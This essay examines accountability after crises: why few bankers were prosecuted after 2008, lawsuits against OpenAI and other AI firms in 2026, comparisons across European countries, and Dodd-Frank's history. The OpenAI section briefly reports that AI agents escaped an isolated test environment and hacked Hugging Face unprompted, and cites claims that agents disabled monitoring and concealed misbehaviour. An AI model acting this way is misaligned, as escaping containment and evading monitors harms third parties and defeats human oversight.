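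The law professor Brandon Garrett collected these agreements for *Too Big to Jail* (2014) and found that in about two-thirds of them prosecutors charged no individuals. Eisinger argues in *The Chickenshit Club* (2017) that the Justice Department lost its nerve and, after the Arthur Andersen case and several defeats in court, forgot how to build cases against executives. The book's title comes from James Comey, who used the phrase when he was the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan to describe colleagues who had never lost a case because they had taken only easy ones.

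There is less support for the common suspicion that prosecutors went easy on banks because they hoped to work for them. Rakoff rejected it, arguing that nothing helps a prosecutor's career as much as convicting somebody famous. He suggested that a careful prosecutor might have worried about the government's own role. Officials had encouraged risky lending and later arranged bank mergers, so an executive could have told a jury that he was doing what the government wanted.

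The department partly accepted the criticism. In February 2015 Holder gave federal prosecutors 90 days to report whether they could bring cases against individuals over the conduct behind the mortgage settlements, but no charges against senior executives followed. That September the department, under his successor, Loretta Lynch, announced that companies would get credit for cooperating only if they identified every individual involved in misconduct. It relaxed the rule in 2018.

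Intent is hard to prove, which explains some failures, including the Bear Stearns verdict. Staffing and the habit of settling better explain why so few cases reached a jury. An angry public could not easily correct either, and by the time officials acknowledged the problem, the evidence was old and the legal deadlines were passing.

### State lawsuits against OpenAI

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that AI agents it was testing had escaped an environment meant to isolate them and, without being told to, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

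California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack on 16 November. The state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" given the company's poor security (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes the suit's two main legal theories. One is deception, because OpenAI promised safety while allegedly developing models that ignore instructions and conceal their misbehaviour. The other is public nuisance, an old doctrine that lets a state stop conduct that unreasonably endangers the public.

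Under nuisance law, California does not have to prove that any executive meant to deceive anyone, a requirement that defeated many cases against bankers. But courts disagree about how far the doctrine extends to business conduct. California's courts used it to make paint companies pay for removing lead paint, while Oklahoma's highest court refused in 2021 to apply it to opioid sales. OpenAI could also argue that the July attack harmed only one company and that the wider danger is still hypothetical.

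Much of the evidence in California's suit comes from OpenAI. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, cites the company's October report that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A company that expects such reports to be used against it may publish fewer of them, although Bonta also accuses OpenAI of a lack of transparency. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them. The state cannot seek prison sentences in a civil suit.

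Other states had already sued over ChatGPT's effects on its users. Florida was first, on 1 June. Eight more followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Their complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). They mainly claim that OpenAI told parents and other customers that ChatGPT was safe when it could encourage violence and suicide or give dangerous medical advice. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent.

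The states want court orders, civil penalties and damages. Some also ask courts to restrict the development of self-improving AI unless OpenAI can show that the AI is aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). That request resembles the demands of marchers outside AI offices and differs greatly from ordinary consumer protection. Iowa separately challenges how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

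Seven of the eight attorneys general suing OpenAI are Republicans, and 42 attorneys general joined the 2023 litigation against Meta, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Public hostility to AI companies gave the eight a reason to sue, and Florida's attorney general put the lawsuit in his campaign advertising. But they also had a tested method, since Meta had just agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety, as Levy (2026) reported in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. The states might therefore have sued OpenAI even if the public had been calmer.

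More cases may follow. Alabama opened an investigation of OpenAI and Sam Altman in August (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Delaware, which had approved OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company a year earlier, has served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena over the July attack (Baker, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

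### Lawsuits over deaths

Families have also sued OpenAI, mainly for product liability and negligence. They argue that the company designed ChatGPT unsafely or failed to take reasonable care, and that someone died as a result. One plaintiff is the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon. He told KQED that conversations with ChatGPT had convinced his son that a person of his character was bound to suffer (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, 2026). Another family argues that the chatbot in effect practised medicine without a licence when it planned a patient's withdrawal from anti-seizure drugs (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

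California's courts have grouped many of these cases so that one judge can handle the issues they share. The hardest issue will probably be causation, because a person in distress is usually under several pressures, and OpenAI can argue that the others caused the harm.

Earlier suits against Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, ended without a ruling on that question. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss a case over the death of a 14-year-old, and would not accept at that stage that a chatbot's words were protected speech. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had hired Character.AI's founders, agreed to settle with several families on undisclosed terms. This spared the families a long trial, though the public would have learned more from one.

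The most damaging allegations concern a shooting in February 2026 at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The attacker killed two relatives at home and then six people at the school, five of them children. In June 2025, OpenAI's safety team had flagged the attacker's conversations about gun violence. The province's lawsuit, citing whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, alleges that staff recommended telling the police but Altman and other leaders overruled them. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) reports that the province wants OpenAI to cover costs such as a new school and mental health care.

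Teachers, students and the school's principal filed their own suits, alleging a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities (The Straits Times, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026). OpenAI and Altman now face 37 claims (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*).

If the whistleblowers are right, these plaintiffs have evidence that OpenAI's leaders received a specific warning and rejected it. Prosecutors of bankers rarely had such evidence. The plaintiffs still have to persuade a court that OpenAI had a legal duty to call the police. California has required psychotherapists since the 1970s to protect people whom a patient seriously threatens, but OpenAI is not a therapist and may not have known whom the user meant to attack.

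### The authors' settlement with Anthropic

The largest payment so far came from a lawsuit that few angry voters had heard of, which three authors filed against Anthropic in 2024 for copying books to train Claude. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books the company had bought was legal, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. He then allowed the authors to represent everyone whose books were in that library.

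Copyright law lets a jury award up to $150,000 for each work that a company has deliberately copied. The case covered about 480,000 books, so Anthropic could have owed up to about $72 billion. It settled for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 a book, and Judge Alsup gave preliminary approval in September 2025. No executive paid any of the settlement, which was less than 1 percent of the company's valuation at the time. Anthropic did not have to stop training models on books.

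This supports Olson's theory more than it supports any theory about anger. The rights to half a million books belong to a large, scattered group, and most of its members would never have sued over $3,000. The class action let a few authors and their lawyers act for all of them, and the law had already set the damages for each violation.

### Claims against executives personally

Altman is the AI executive most exposed to personal claims. Florida is suing him and OpenAI, accusing both of ignoring safety warnings. The state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation of its deceptive practices law, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The total would depend on what a court counts as a violation. The maximum penalty would be $1 million if the court counted a hundred misleading statements, but $10 billion if it counted each of a million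 Floridian users.

Altman might not have to pay out of his own pocket, even as a defendant. Companies usually buy insurance for their executives and promise to cover their legal costs, and many also cover damages if the executive acted in good faith. It would be harder for an executive to get the company or its insurer to pay after a finding of deliberate fraud.

Florida also opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in 2026, after prosecutors read conversations between ChatGPT and the gunman who killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025 (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). No charges had been reported by early December. Prosecutors would have to identify a person or company with the state of mind that the crime requires, and a chatbot's answers do not show what anyone at OpenAI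 knew. In September, the state asked the court in its civil case to stop OpenAI's development work (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*).

Prosecutors in Paris extended a criminal investigation of the social network X to Grok, the xAI chatbot built into it, over sexual deepfakes and Holocaust denial. They searched X's Paris offices in February 2026.

| Case | Legal theory | Status in December 2026 | Who pays or would pay |
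|---|---|---|---|
| California | Public nuisance, deception | Filed in November | OpenAI |
| Eight states | Consumer protection, children's privacy | Filed in October in eight state courts | OpenAI |
| Florida | Deception, negligence, defective product, nuisance | Pending since June; separate criminal inquiry | OpenAI, Altman |
| Families of ChatGPT users | Unsafe design, negligence | Pending, many grouped in California | OpenAI; Altman in some suits |
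| Tumbler Ridge | Negligence, failure to warn | Pending in federal court | OpenAI, Altman |
| Families of Character.AI users | Unsafe design, negligence | Settlement agreed in January | Character.AI, Google |
| Authors | Copyright | Settled for $1.5 billion | Anthropic |

### Whether a disaster would put AI leaders on trial

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, expects much harsher treatment. In *Holly's basilisk*, she imagines a "warning shot", a disaster bad enough to convince the world of the danger but small enough to survive. She predicts that AI leaders would then face something like the Nuremberg trials of Nazi leaders, and writes that "you're probably going to jail". She argues that having built the technology legally would not help them, because the defendants at Nuremberg also claimed that no law had forbidden what they did.

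No large bank's chief executive went to prison over the 2008 crisis, even though it was a huge disaster, an official commission blamed named institutions for it, and the public was furious. American courts cannot simply use the Nuremberg trials of Nazi leaders as a precedent for prosecuting executives, because the Constitution forbids punishing people under a law passed after the act. The Nuremberg judges also came from countries that had just won a war and occupied Germany, which American courts could not claim as a basis for their authority.

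AI executives could, however, be easier to prosecute than bankers in two respects. Elmore argues that they have been "writing their own prosecution" by warning of catastrophe while continuing to build. Prosecutors struggled to show that bankers knew their securities were dangerous, but several AI executives have said publicly that their technology could kill people. Such statements could help prove recklessness, which means knowing of a serious risk and ignoring it. Recklessness can support a manslaughter charge when people die. The statements would do little to prove fraud, which depends on hiding something. Governments would also have less reason to fear that a trial might damage the economy, because in Elmore's scenario they have already decided to halt AI development.

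Industrial disasters may be a better guide than Nuremberg or Wall Street. After an explosion killed 29 West Virginia miners in 2010, a jury convicted Don Blankenship, the mining company's chief executive, of conspiring to break safety rules, and he served a year in prison. The former head of a peanut company received a 28-year sentence after knowingly shipping contaminated food that killed nine people. But after the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 workers, BP pleaded guilty to manslaughter and paid $4 billion, while prosecutors dropped the manslaughter charges against two supervisors. The mining and peanut executives went to prison because they had broken existing rules, and witnesses and records tied them to the violations. A prosecutor could make a similar case against the head of an AI company only if the law had required specific precautions before the disaster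 and evidence showed that the executive had chosen to skip them.

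## Comparing countries: why some jailed bankers and others did not

Several European countries had failing banks and angry voters after 2008, but their courts punished very different numbers of bankers. Iceland, with about 320,000 people, convicted the chief executives of its three largest banks, while Britain convicted no senior banker over a bank's failure. This difference suggests that anger alone did not decide who went to prison.

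### Iceland's protests and investigations

Glitnir, Kaupthing and Landsbanki made up 97 percent of Iceland's banking sector and collapsed within days of each other in October 2008. The banking system was ten times the size of the economy, so the state could not have covered the losses. Emergency legislation let officials take control of the failing banks and create new ones from them, as BIS's *The banking crisis in Iceland* (2020) explains.

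Icelanders protested outside parliament most Saturdays in the autumn of 2008. In January 2009 the crowds grew, banged pots and pans, and threw stones at the building. *The Politics of Justice* (Ingimundarson 2012) describes the riots as the most serious since the country joined NATO in 1949. In a later survey by the sociologist Jón Gunnar Bernburg, about a quarter of adults in the Reykjavik area said they had taken part. The protests led the Social Democrats to leave their coalition with the conservative Independence Party, and the left won the election that spring.

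Parliament had set up the investigations before the new government took office. In December 2008, while the Independence Party's Geir Haarde was still prime minister, it created a commission to find out what had happened and a special prosecutor to look for crimes. *Crisis and Punishment* (Kovras and Pagliari, 2020) reports that some bankers had offered to tell a commission the truth in exchange for an amnesty, but that politicians refused.

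The commission published its report of more than 2,000 pages in April 2010. It found that the banks' owners had borrowed far too much from their own banks and that collapse had been inevitable since the end of 2006. Anyone who obstructed its work risked up to two years in jail, but witnesses knew that prosecutors would not use their testimony in court. Kovras (2018), in *How to deal with the next financial crisis*, thinks this made them more candid. Supermarkets sold the report, and it became a bestseller.

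Nobody answered the first advertisement for the job of Iceland's special prosecutor. Ólafur Hauksson, a policeman from a small fishing village, applied after others encouraged him to, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported. His office opened in February 2009 with five staff and enough money for a handful of cases. By 2012 it had 110 staff, nearly as many people as the FBI had assigned to review mortgage fraud reports for the whole United States in about 2007. Hjálmarsson (2021), in *Transitional Justice After Economic Crisis*, attributes this growth partly to Eva Joly, a French prosecutor hired by the government as an adviser, who publicly appealed for more resources in March 2009.

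Hauksson's office could also demand bank records without a court order. The suspects no longer ran the old banks, so they could not use the banks' lawyers and managers to resist. Iceland's financial regulator investigated suspicious share trading and sent the prosecutor more cases than anyone else. American regulators sent prosecutors very few cases after 2008.

### The Icelandic verdicts

In the best-known case, Kaupthing announced shortly before it failed that a Qatari investor, Sheikh Mohammed bin Khalifa Al-Thani, had bought 5 percent of its shares. This briefly raised confidence in the bank. According to VoxEU, Kaupthing had secretly and illegally financed the purchase, and the sheikh risked nothing. In December 2013 a court sentenced four men, including the bank's chief executive and chairman, to between three and five and a half years. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions in 2015.

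In a second case, courts convicted nine people from Kaupthing of manipulating its share price. According to Vísir, the bank had been the largest buyer of its own shares and accounted for 42 percent of trading in them during its last year.

The special prosecutor received 202 cases connected with the crisis and brought charges in 24. By the end of 2019, courts had finished 19 of these, convicting at least one defendant in 14 and acquitting everyone in the other five. Hjálmarsson counts 36 people with sentences totalling more than 96 years, an average of about two years and eight months. In November 2016, the criminologist Gunnlaugsson (2016) put the number sentenced to prison at close to twenty, while Kovras wrote of 40 successful prosecutions two years later. Appeals were continuing, some sentences were partly suspended, and some defendants were the banks' favoured borrowers rather than bankers.

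Time in prison was often much shorter than the sentence. Three of the men in the Al-Thani case left an open prison in April 2016 after about a year, because parliament had just allowed prisoners to serve more of their sentences outside prison, wearing electronic tags.

In 2019 the European Court of Human Rights also ruled that the Kaupthing defendants had not had an impartial court. One judge's son had been the bank's head of legal affairs after its collapse, and the judge's wife had sat on the regulator's board while it was investigating Kaupthing, according to Delano's *Former Kaupthing Luxembourg CEO gets ECHR justification*. Fredman (2019), in *EIT*, reported that the court rejected the defendants' complaints about access to evidence and missing witnesses. The following year, in *Case of Sigríður Elín Sigfúsdóttir v. Iceland* (2020), the court found the same fault in the trial of a senior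 bank manager, because one of the five judges had lost a significant sum in the crash. These rulings show how hard it was for such a small country to find judges whom the crisis had not affected, though they do not mean that the defendants were innocent.

Parliament also voted 33 to 30 to charge Haarde with negligence, but decided not to charge three other ministers. Public support for the case fell to 44 percent soon after the vote. In 2012 a special court convicted Haarde of failing to hold cabinet meetings about the danger, acquitted him on the other charges and imposed no punishment. He later became Iceland's ambassador in Washington. Hjálmarsson and Kovras consider the trial a mistake that divided the country.

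### Ireland and Spain

Ireland guaranteed its banks' debts in 2008 and nationalised Anglo Irish Bank, a large property lender, the following January. The Irish Times' *Who's who of the Anglo trials* describes the six cases that prosecutors then brought against Anglo's executives. The most important concerned a scheme to make the bank look healthier in 2008. Anglo sent €7.2 billion to another lender, Irish Life & Permanent, which sent it back through its insurance arm so that it looked like customers' deposits. In July 2016 a judge jailed two Anglo executives and Irish Life & Permanent's chief executive for terms of two to three and a half years.

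David Drumm, Anglo's chief executive, had moved to Massachusetts and was not extradited until 2016. In 2018 he was sentenced to six years in prison. The judge said she was sentencing him for two offences and not for Ireland's financial collapse, according to AOL's *Ex-Anglo-Irish bank chief David Drumm jailed for six years for fraud* (2018).

Prosecutors twice failed to convict Seán FitzPatrick, Anglo's former chairman, of keeping millions of euros in loans hidden from the auditors. The first trial ended in 2015 after it emerged that an investigator had shredded documents. In May 2017, on day 127 of the second trial, the judge ordered an acquittal, mainly because investigators had coached the two most important witnesses. The Department of Business, Enterprise and Innovation's *An account of the shortcomings identified by Judge Aylmer* (2018) acknowledges that the staff who took their statements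 had not been trained to do so. The agency responsible had begun this huge investigation with two accountants, six lawyers and eight police officers. CLMR's *Ireland* reports that the government also cut the police fraud bureau's budget by 21 percent between 2008 and 2011.

In Spain, protesters helped start the main prosecution. Rodrigo Rato, a former economy minister and head of the International Monetary Fund, had merged seven struggling savings banks into Bankia, which sold shares to the public in July 2011. The government had to rescue it the next year, and some 300,000 small investors lost money. Activists calling themselves 15MpaRato, after the mass protests that began on 15 May 2011, filed one of the first lawsuits behind the trial, according to The Local. Spanish law lets citizens bring criminal complaints even if they are not victims.

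Prosecutors asked for eight and a half years in prison for Rato, but the court acquitted him and 33 other defendants in September 2020 (DW, *Former IMF chief Rato acquitted in Spain bank trial*, 2020). According to BBC's *Spain Bankia trial*, the judges ruled that "all necessary institutions" had approved the share sale. Rato was already serving four and a half years in prison for spending the bank's money on himself with company credit cards.

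An Irish judge had reasoned similarly in 2014, when he gave two Anglo executives community service for illegal loans, because the regulator had approved the scheme. Rakoff had suspected that American executives would defend themselves by pointing to the government's own role, a defence that worked in Ireland and Spain.

### Britain and Germany

British prosecutors charged nobody over the failures of Royal Bank of Scotland, HBOS or Northern Rock. They did charge Barclays and four of its former executives, including the chief executive, John Varley. Barclays had avoided a government rescue by raising money from Qatar in 2008, and the executives had allegedly hidden £322 million in fees paid to the Qataris. Judges threw out the case against Varley in 2019, and a jury acquitted the other three the following year.

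Tom Hayes, a trader who had not caused any bank to fail, received the harshest British sentence for a banker in this period. Banks then reported daily the interest rate at which they could borrow, and the average, called LIBOR, determined payments on loans and investments around the world. Hayes admitted asking colleagues for figures that would help his trades, but said he had wanted only figures within the range the bank might really have paid. A jury convicted him in 2015, and he served five and a half years of a 14-year sentence that was later reduced to 11.

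In July 2025 the UK Supreme Court unanimously quashed the convictions of Hayes and another trader, Carlo Palombo. The trial judge had told the jury that, as a matter of law, a rate chosen partly for commercial advantage could not be an honest answer. The jury should have decided whether it was honest, according to the court's judgment in *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)* (2025). The justices thought there was "ample evidence" on which a properly instructed jury could have convicted Hayes, but the Serious Fraud Office decided not to seek a retrial. It had won nine convictions for rate-rigging, and five of the others may also be unsafe, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Criminal proceedings/matters concluded* (2025).

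Germany's first verdict came in July 2010, when a court gave Stefan Ortseifen, former head of the bank IKB, a ten-month suspended sentence for a press release that had played down the bank's exposure to American mortgages. Two later cases ended in payments instead of convictions. Georg Funke, who had run Hypo Real Estate until its rescue, went on trial over its accounts in 2017, and the court closed the case in return for €18,000. A court acquitted the former board of HSH Nordbank in 2014, but federal judges overturned the acquittals, and that case also ended with payments.

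| Country | Outcome | Offences charged | Years from the bank's crisis to the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iceland | 36 people sentenced | Market manipulation, breach of trust, insider trading | 5 (Al-Thani case) |
| Ireland | 6 people convicted in the Anglo trials, plus 2 whose convictions judges quashed | Conspiracy to defraud, false accounting, illegal loans, hiding accounts from tax officials | 9 (Drumm) |
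| Spain | Rato convicted over credit cards, acquitted over Bankia | Embezzlement; investor fraud and false accounting | 5; 8 |
| United Kingdom | No convictions over a bank's failure | Conspiracy to commit fraud (Barclays) | 11 (Varley) |
| Germany | One suspended sentence for a bank's chief executive | Market manipulation | 3 (Ortseifen) |

Even the successful prosecutions were rarely for causing the crisis. Kaupthing's managers and Drumm went to prison for making failing banks look healthy, much like Serageldin in New York. Roger McCormick of the London School of Economics told Channel 4 News that most countries had no offence of causing a bank to collapse.

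### Which explanations survive

Kovras and Pagliari compared Iceland with Cyprus, where the crisis came in 2013. Cyprus's banking sector was also enormous, at almost eight times the size of its economy, and the country had its first mass protests since 1974. But its government left the investigation to existing police and officials, with perhaps 25 to 30 investigators who had little relevant experience. The former attorney general admitted that "we didn't even understand the crime".

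| Country | Main banks | New prosecutor for the crisis | New head of government | Mass protests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iceland | Failed | Yes | 2009 | Yes |
| Cyprus | One closed, others saved | No | 2013 | Yes |
| Ireland | Saved, though Anglo later closed | No | 2011 | Yes |
| Spain | Saved | No | 2011 | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Saved | No | 2010 | Some |
| Germany | Saved | No | No | Few |

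Cyprus had large banks, mass protests and a change of government but made no serious effort to prosecute, which counts against three of the explanations. Its new government did little even though it could have blamed its predecessors. Iceland, by contrast, created its special prosecutor under the party that had been in power during the boom.

Differences in criminal law do not explain much either. Icelandic prosecutors relied heavily on criminal breach of trust, an offence that covers people who misuse their authority over someone else's money. According to *Criminal Proceedings in the Wake of the Icelandic Banking Crisis* (Gunnarsson and Stefánsson, 2020), reckless lending can qualify. Prosecutors do not have to show that anyone was deceived, which avoids some of the difficulty of proving fraud. But German prosecutors charged HSH Nordbank's board with a similar offence and did not win a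 conviction.

The differences between countries fit better with whether their banks survived. Kovras and Pagliari argue that politicians hesitate to investigate a bank they are trying to save, because bad publicity could frighten away depositors and investors. An Icelandic prosecutor told them that if the banks had survived, "nobody would have wanted to rock the boat". Cyprus took no action over corruption at its cooperative bank while it was looking for private investors. It set up an inquiry only in 2018, when it sold the healthy part of the bank to a competitor. Public anger over the terms of the sale was another reason for the inquiry.

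Ireland's trials give this explanation some support, because all six concerned Anglo, which the state eventually closed, and none concerned the two larger banks it kept open. But American prosecutors charged no executives of Lehman Brothers, which failed completely. A bank's collapse removes one reason to protect its bankers, but prosecutors still need the staff and evidence to convict them.

A well-staffed prosecutor is therefore the other plausible explanation. Before the crash, Iceland was no better prepared than Cyprus. The UN Human Rights Council noted that Iceland's justice system was too weak for banks of that size. Iceland built up the necessary expertise after the crash, but Ireland did so too late for the FitzPatrick case. Specialists do not guarantee convictions, though, since Britain already had the Serious Fraud Office to prosecute complex fraud and it still lost the Barclays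 case.

The comparison cannot separate these two explanations, because only Iceland, of the six countries, had nearly all its banks fail, and only Iceland created a special prosecutor. Icelandic bankers may also have committed more crimes, or crimes that were easier to prove. Conviction counts cannot settle this, since countries that investigate less also discover less. Kovras and Pagliari acknowledge that they studied only two countries and could not rule out political culture as an explanation, although Denmark, where people also trust their institutions, did not follow Iceland's example. *Prosecuting White-Collar Financial Crime* (Rex and Panas, 2022) compared Ireland and Spain with the United States and found several legal, economic and political differences that only partly explained the outcomes.

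Public anger still mattered in Iceland. Kovras and Pagliari think any party that ignored it would have lost votes at the next election. Its influence was strongest early on, when parliament was designing the investigations, but the prosecutor's office continued after that influence faded. When the Independence Party returned to government in 2013, the office avoided the budget cuts made elsewhere in the state.

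### Whether the trials restored trust

Icelandic scholars have found little sign that the trials restored trust in politics. Vilhelmsdóttir (2020), in *Political trust in Iceland*, followed opinion up to 2018 and found that trust in parliament had not returned to its pre-crash level, although the economy had recovered. But Nordic Labour Journal's *Iceland* reported that trust in politicians had almost returned. In the same article, the political scientist Ólafur Harðarson said that trust in politicians and banks had plunged in 2009 while trust in the courts and police stayed high. The convictions may have helped the courts keep that trust, but they were not evidence that parliament had improved.

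Ingimundarson thought the commission's report had given people some relief, because nearly everyone accepted its account of the crash. Haarde's trial gave them much less. More than 40 witnesses testified, including ministers and bankers, and none apologised or admitted a mistake.

Kovras also claims that holding bankers accountable may have protected Iceland from demagogues, but events that Hjálmarsson describes are hard to reconcile with this. In 2013 the Progressive Party, which he calls populist, came to power by promising homeowners money at the expense of the failed banks' foreign creditors, whom it portrayed as vultures. Its leader, Sigmundur Davíð Gunnlaugsson, resigned as prime minister in 2016 after leaked documents showed that his wife's offshore company was a creditor of those banks. The scandal brought huge crowds back to parliament to protest, and it makes it harder to tell how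 the bankers' trials had affected trust.

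## Histories of law-making: what was passed, weakened and repealed

Unlike prosecutors, who deal with a few people at a time, legislators can change the rules for a whole industry. Later legislators can undo those rules, often after voters have stopped paying attention. The Dodd-Frank Act is old enough that we can see what public anger added to it and how much of that has lasted.

### The Goldman Sachs emails

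The Obama administration proposed its financial reforms in June 2009, and the House passed a version that December by 223 votes to 202, with no Republican support. Passage was harder in the Senate, where a minority can block a bill with a filibuster, which takes 60 of the 100 senators to end. Democrats lost their sixtieth seat in January 2010, when the Republican Scott Brown won a special election in Massachusetts. Christopher Dodd, who chaired the banking committee, negotiated with Republicans for months without reaching agreement. In March the committee approved Dodd's bill on a party-line vote.

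On 16 April 2010 the SEC sued Goldman Sachs for fraud. It accused the bank of selling investors a mortgage security without telling them that a hedge fund had helped choose the mortgages and was betting against them. Goldman settled in July for $550 million. On 27 April the bank's executives appeared before the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which could compel companies to hand over documents. Its chairman, the Michigan Democrat Carl Levin, had been investigating the crisis for nearly a year and a half. Culpepper told Grossmann that Goldman handed over two million emails, thinking nobody would get through them, but that Levin's staff did.

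Levin wanted to show that Goldman had sold mortgage securities to clients while holding "short" positions, which are bets that such securities would lose value. Before the hearing, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations quoted four of the emails in a press release, *Senate Subcommittee Investigating Financial Crisis Releases Documents on Role of Investment Banks*. In one, Lloyd Blankfein wrote, "We lost money, then made more than we lost because of shorts." In another, an employee reported that the bank would lose $2.5 million when some securities it had assembled failed, but would make $5 million from a bet against them.

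In the email that people remember, a Goldman executive used the phrase "shitty deal" to describe Timberwolf, a bundle of mortgage debt that the bank had sold to clients. Levin kept repeating the phrase during the hearing, which lasted nearly 11 hours, according to PBS NewsHour's *Live-blogging the Goldman Hearing* (2010). When he asked the bank's chief financial officer, David Viniar, how the email made him feel, Viniar answered that it was unfortunate to have that in an email.

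Goldman denied that it had profited from a massive bet against housing, and one executive told the senators, "We did not cause the financial crisis" (The Washington Times, 2010). The bank argued that its clients were professional investors who wanted these securities and could judge the risk. The emails show that the bank made money when its clients lost it, but they do not refute this defence. Profiting in this way was often legal, and the Justice Department later decided that it could not prove a crime. The argument for a new law is strong when conduct is outrageous but hard to prosecute because it is legal.

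### Whether the hearing broke the filibuster

Republicans blocked Dodd's bill on 26 April, again on the day of the hearing, and a third time on 28 April, but later that day they gave in and let debate begin. Culpepper told Grossmann that Republicans still opposed the bill but did not want to defend Goldman Sachs on television. Democrats used the bank to argue for reform. In the Congressional Record's *The Need for Financial Reform* (2010), Representative Jackie Speier called Goldman the "biggest poster child" for reform the day after the hearing.

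There is good evidence, however, that the bill would have got the votes it needed without the hearing. Two days before the hearing, Richard Shelby, the banking committee's senior Republican, predicted that Democrats would lose the first vote but added, "I think we will get a bill," according to ThinkAdvisor's *Cloture Vote Fails in Senate on Dodd Bill* (2010). Another Republican, Charles Grassley, had already voted in committee for strict rules on derivatives, the contracts through which firms such as AIG had taken on much of their risk. Republicans also gained from holding out. Shelby said Dodd had given him assurances about future bailouts, and a week later the Senate voted 93 to 5 to remove a $50 billion fund for winding up failing firms. If the filibuster was mainly a bargaining tactic, the hearing may have shortened it by only a few days. The SEC's lawsuit had also made Goldman notorious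 before the hearing began.

The hearing probably had more influence on what the law contained. Dodd's March bill let regulators modify a proposed ban on banks trading for their own profit. In late May, before the House and Senate negotiated the final text, Levin urged them in the Congressional Record (2010) to address the conflicts of interest that the hearing had exposed. The final Act included a firmer trading ban, known as the Volcker Rule, and barred anyone who assembles a mortgage security from betting against it for a year after selling it. Lobbying usually weakens a bill on its way through Congress, so these additions are better evidence for the scandal theory than the end of the filibuster is.

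Senator Scott Brown, whose vote mattered, still weakened the Act by winning an exception that let banks put up to 3 percent of their capital into hedge funds and private equity. He then voted for the bill, which the Senate passed 60 to 39. Obama signed it on 21 July 2010, twelve weeks after the hearing.

### What happened to Dodd-Frank

| Part of the Act | Original purpose | Later history |
|---|---|---|
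| Supervision of large banks | Stress tests, living wills and larger cash reserves for banks with at least $50 billion in assets | Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion in 2018 |
| Volcker Rule | Stop banks trading for their own profit | Regulators finished it in 2013 and loosened it in 2019 and 2020; Congress exempted most small banks in 2018 |
| Derivatives | Make trading safer and move the riskiest kinds out of insured banks | Congress repealed most of the second requirement in 2014 |
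| Conflicts of interest | Stop firms betting against securities they assemble | The SEC adopted the rule in November 2023 |
| Bonuses | Ban pay that encourages excessive risk | Regulators proposed rules in 2011, 2016 and 2024 but never finished them |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Police mortgages, credit cards and other consumer loans | Congress cut its maximum funding by almost half in 2025 |

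Congress left most of the details to regulators. The law firm Davis Polk counted 390 rules that regulators had to write and found that they had finished about 70 percent by the Act's sixth anniversary. The rule on conflicts of interest, which Levin had wanted most, was due within nine months, but the SEC took 13 years to adopt it, and Levin had died by then. Few voters follow the drafting of such rules, which gives companies the advantages Culpepper describes in his account of quiet politics.

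Banks also won changes in Congress. According to The New York Times, Citigroup's recommendations accounted for more than 70 of the 85 lines in a 2013 House bill to let banks keep more of their derivatives trading. In December 2014 Congress put similar wording into a spending bill needed to keep the government open.

Quiet politics explains the 2018 law less well, because Congress debated it openly for months. Seventeen members of the Senate's Democratic caucus voted for it, including several who faced re-election that year in states Trump had won. Supporters presented it as relief for community banks, but raising the threshold to $250 billion helped much larger ones. One was Silicon Valley Bank, whose chief executive, Greg Becker, had asked senators in 2015 to raise the threshold.

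Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023. It had bought long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose, and depositors withdrew $42 billion in a single day. The government guaranteed every deposit, including those above the insured limit. The Federal Reserve's review concluded that looser rules and less assertive supervision after the 2018 law contributed to the failure. Under the older rules, the bank's cash and easily sold assets would have been about 17 percent below the requirement in February, which might have forced it to act sooner. But the 2018 law still allowed the Federal Reserve to keep strict rules for banks of that size. The bank's managers and supervisors also failed to deal with an obvious risk.

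The failure led regulators to propose in July 2023 that large banks hold about 16 percent more capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. Banks campaigned against the plan, even buying television advertisements during football games. Regulators cut it back sharply in 2024 and never completed it. In November 2025, under President Trump, they loosened a different capital rule. This reduced the capital that the largest banks' main subsidiaries must hold by more than $200 billion, although the reduction for the parent companies was only about $13 billion. Culpepper told Grossmann in April 2026 that the administration was also resisting the international capital standards known as Basel.

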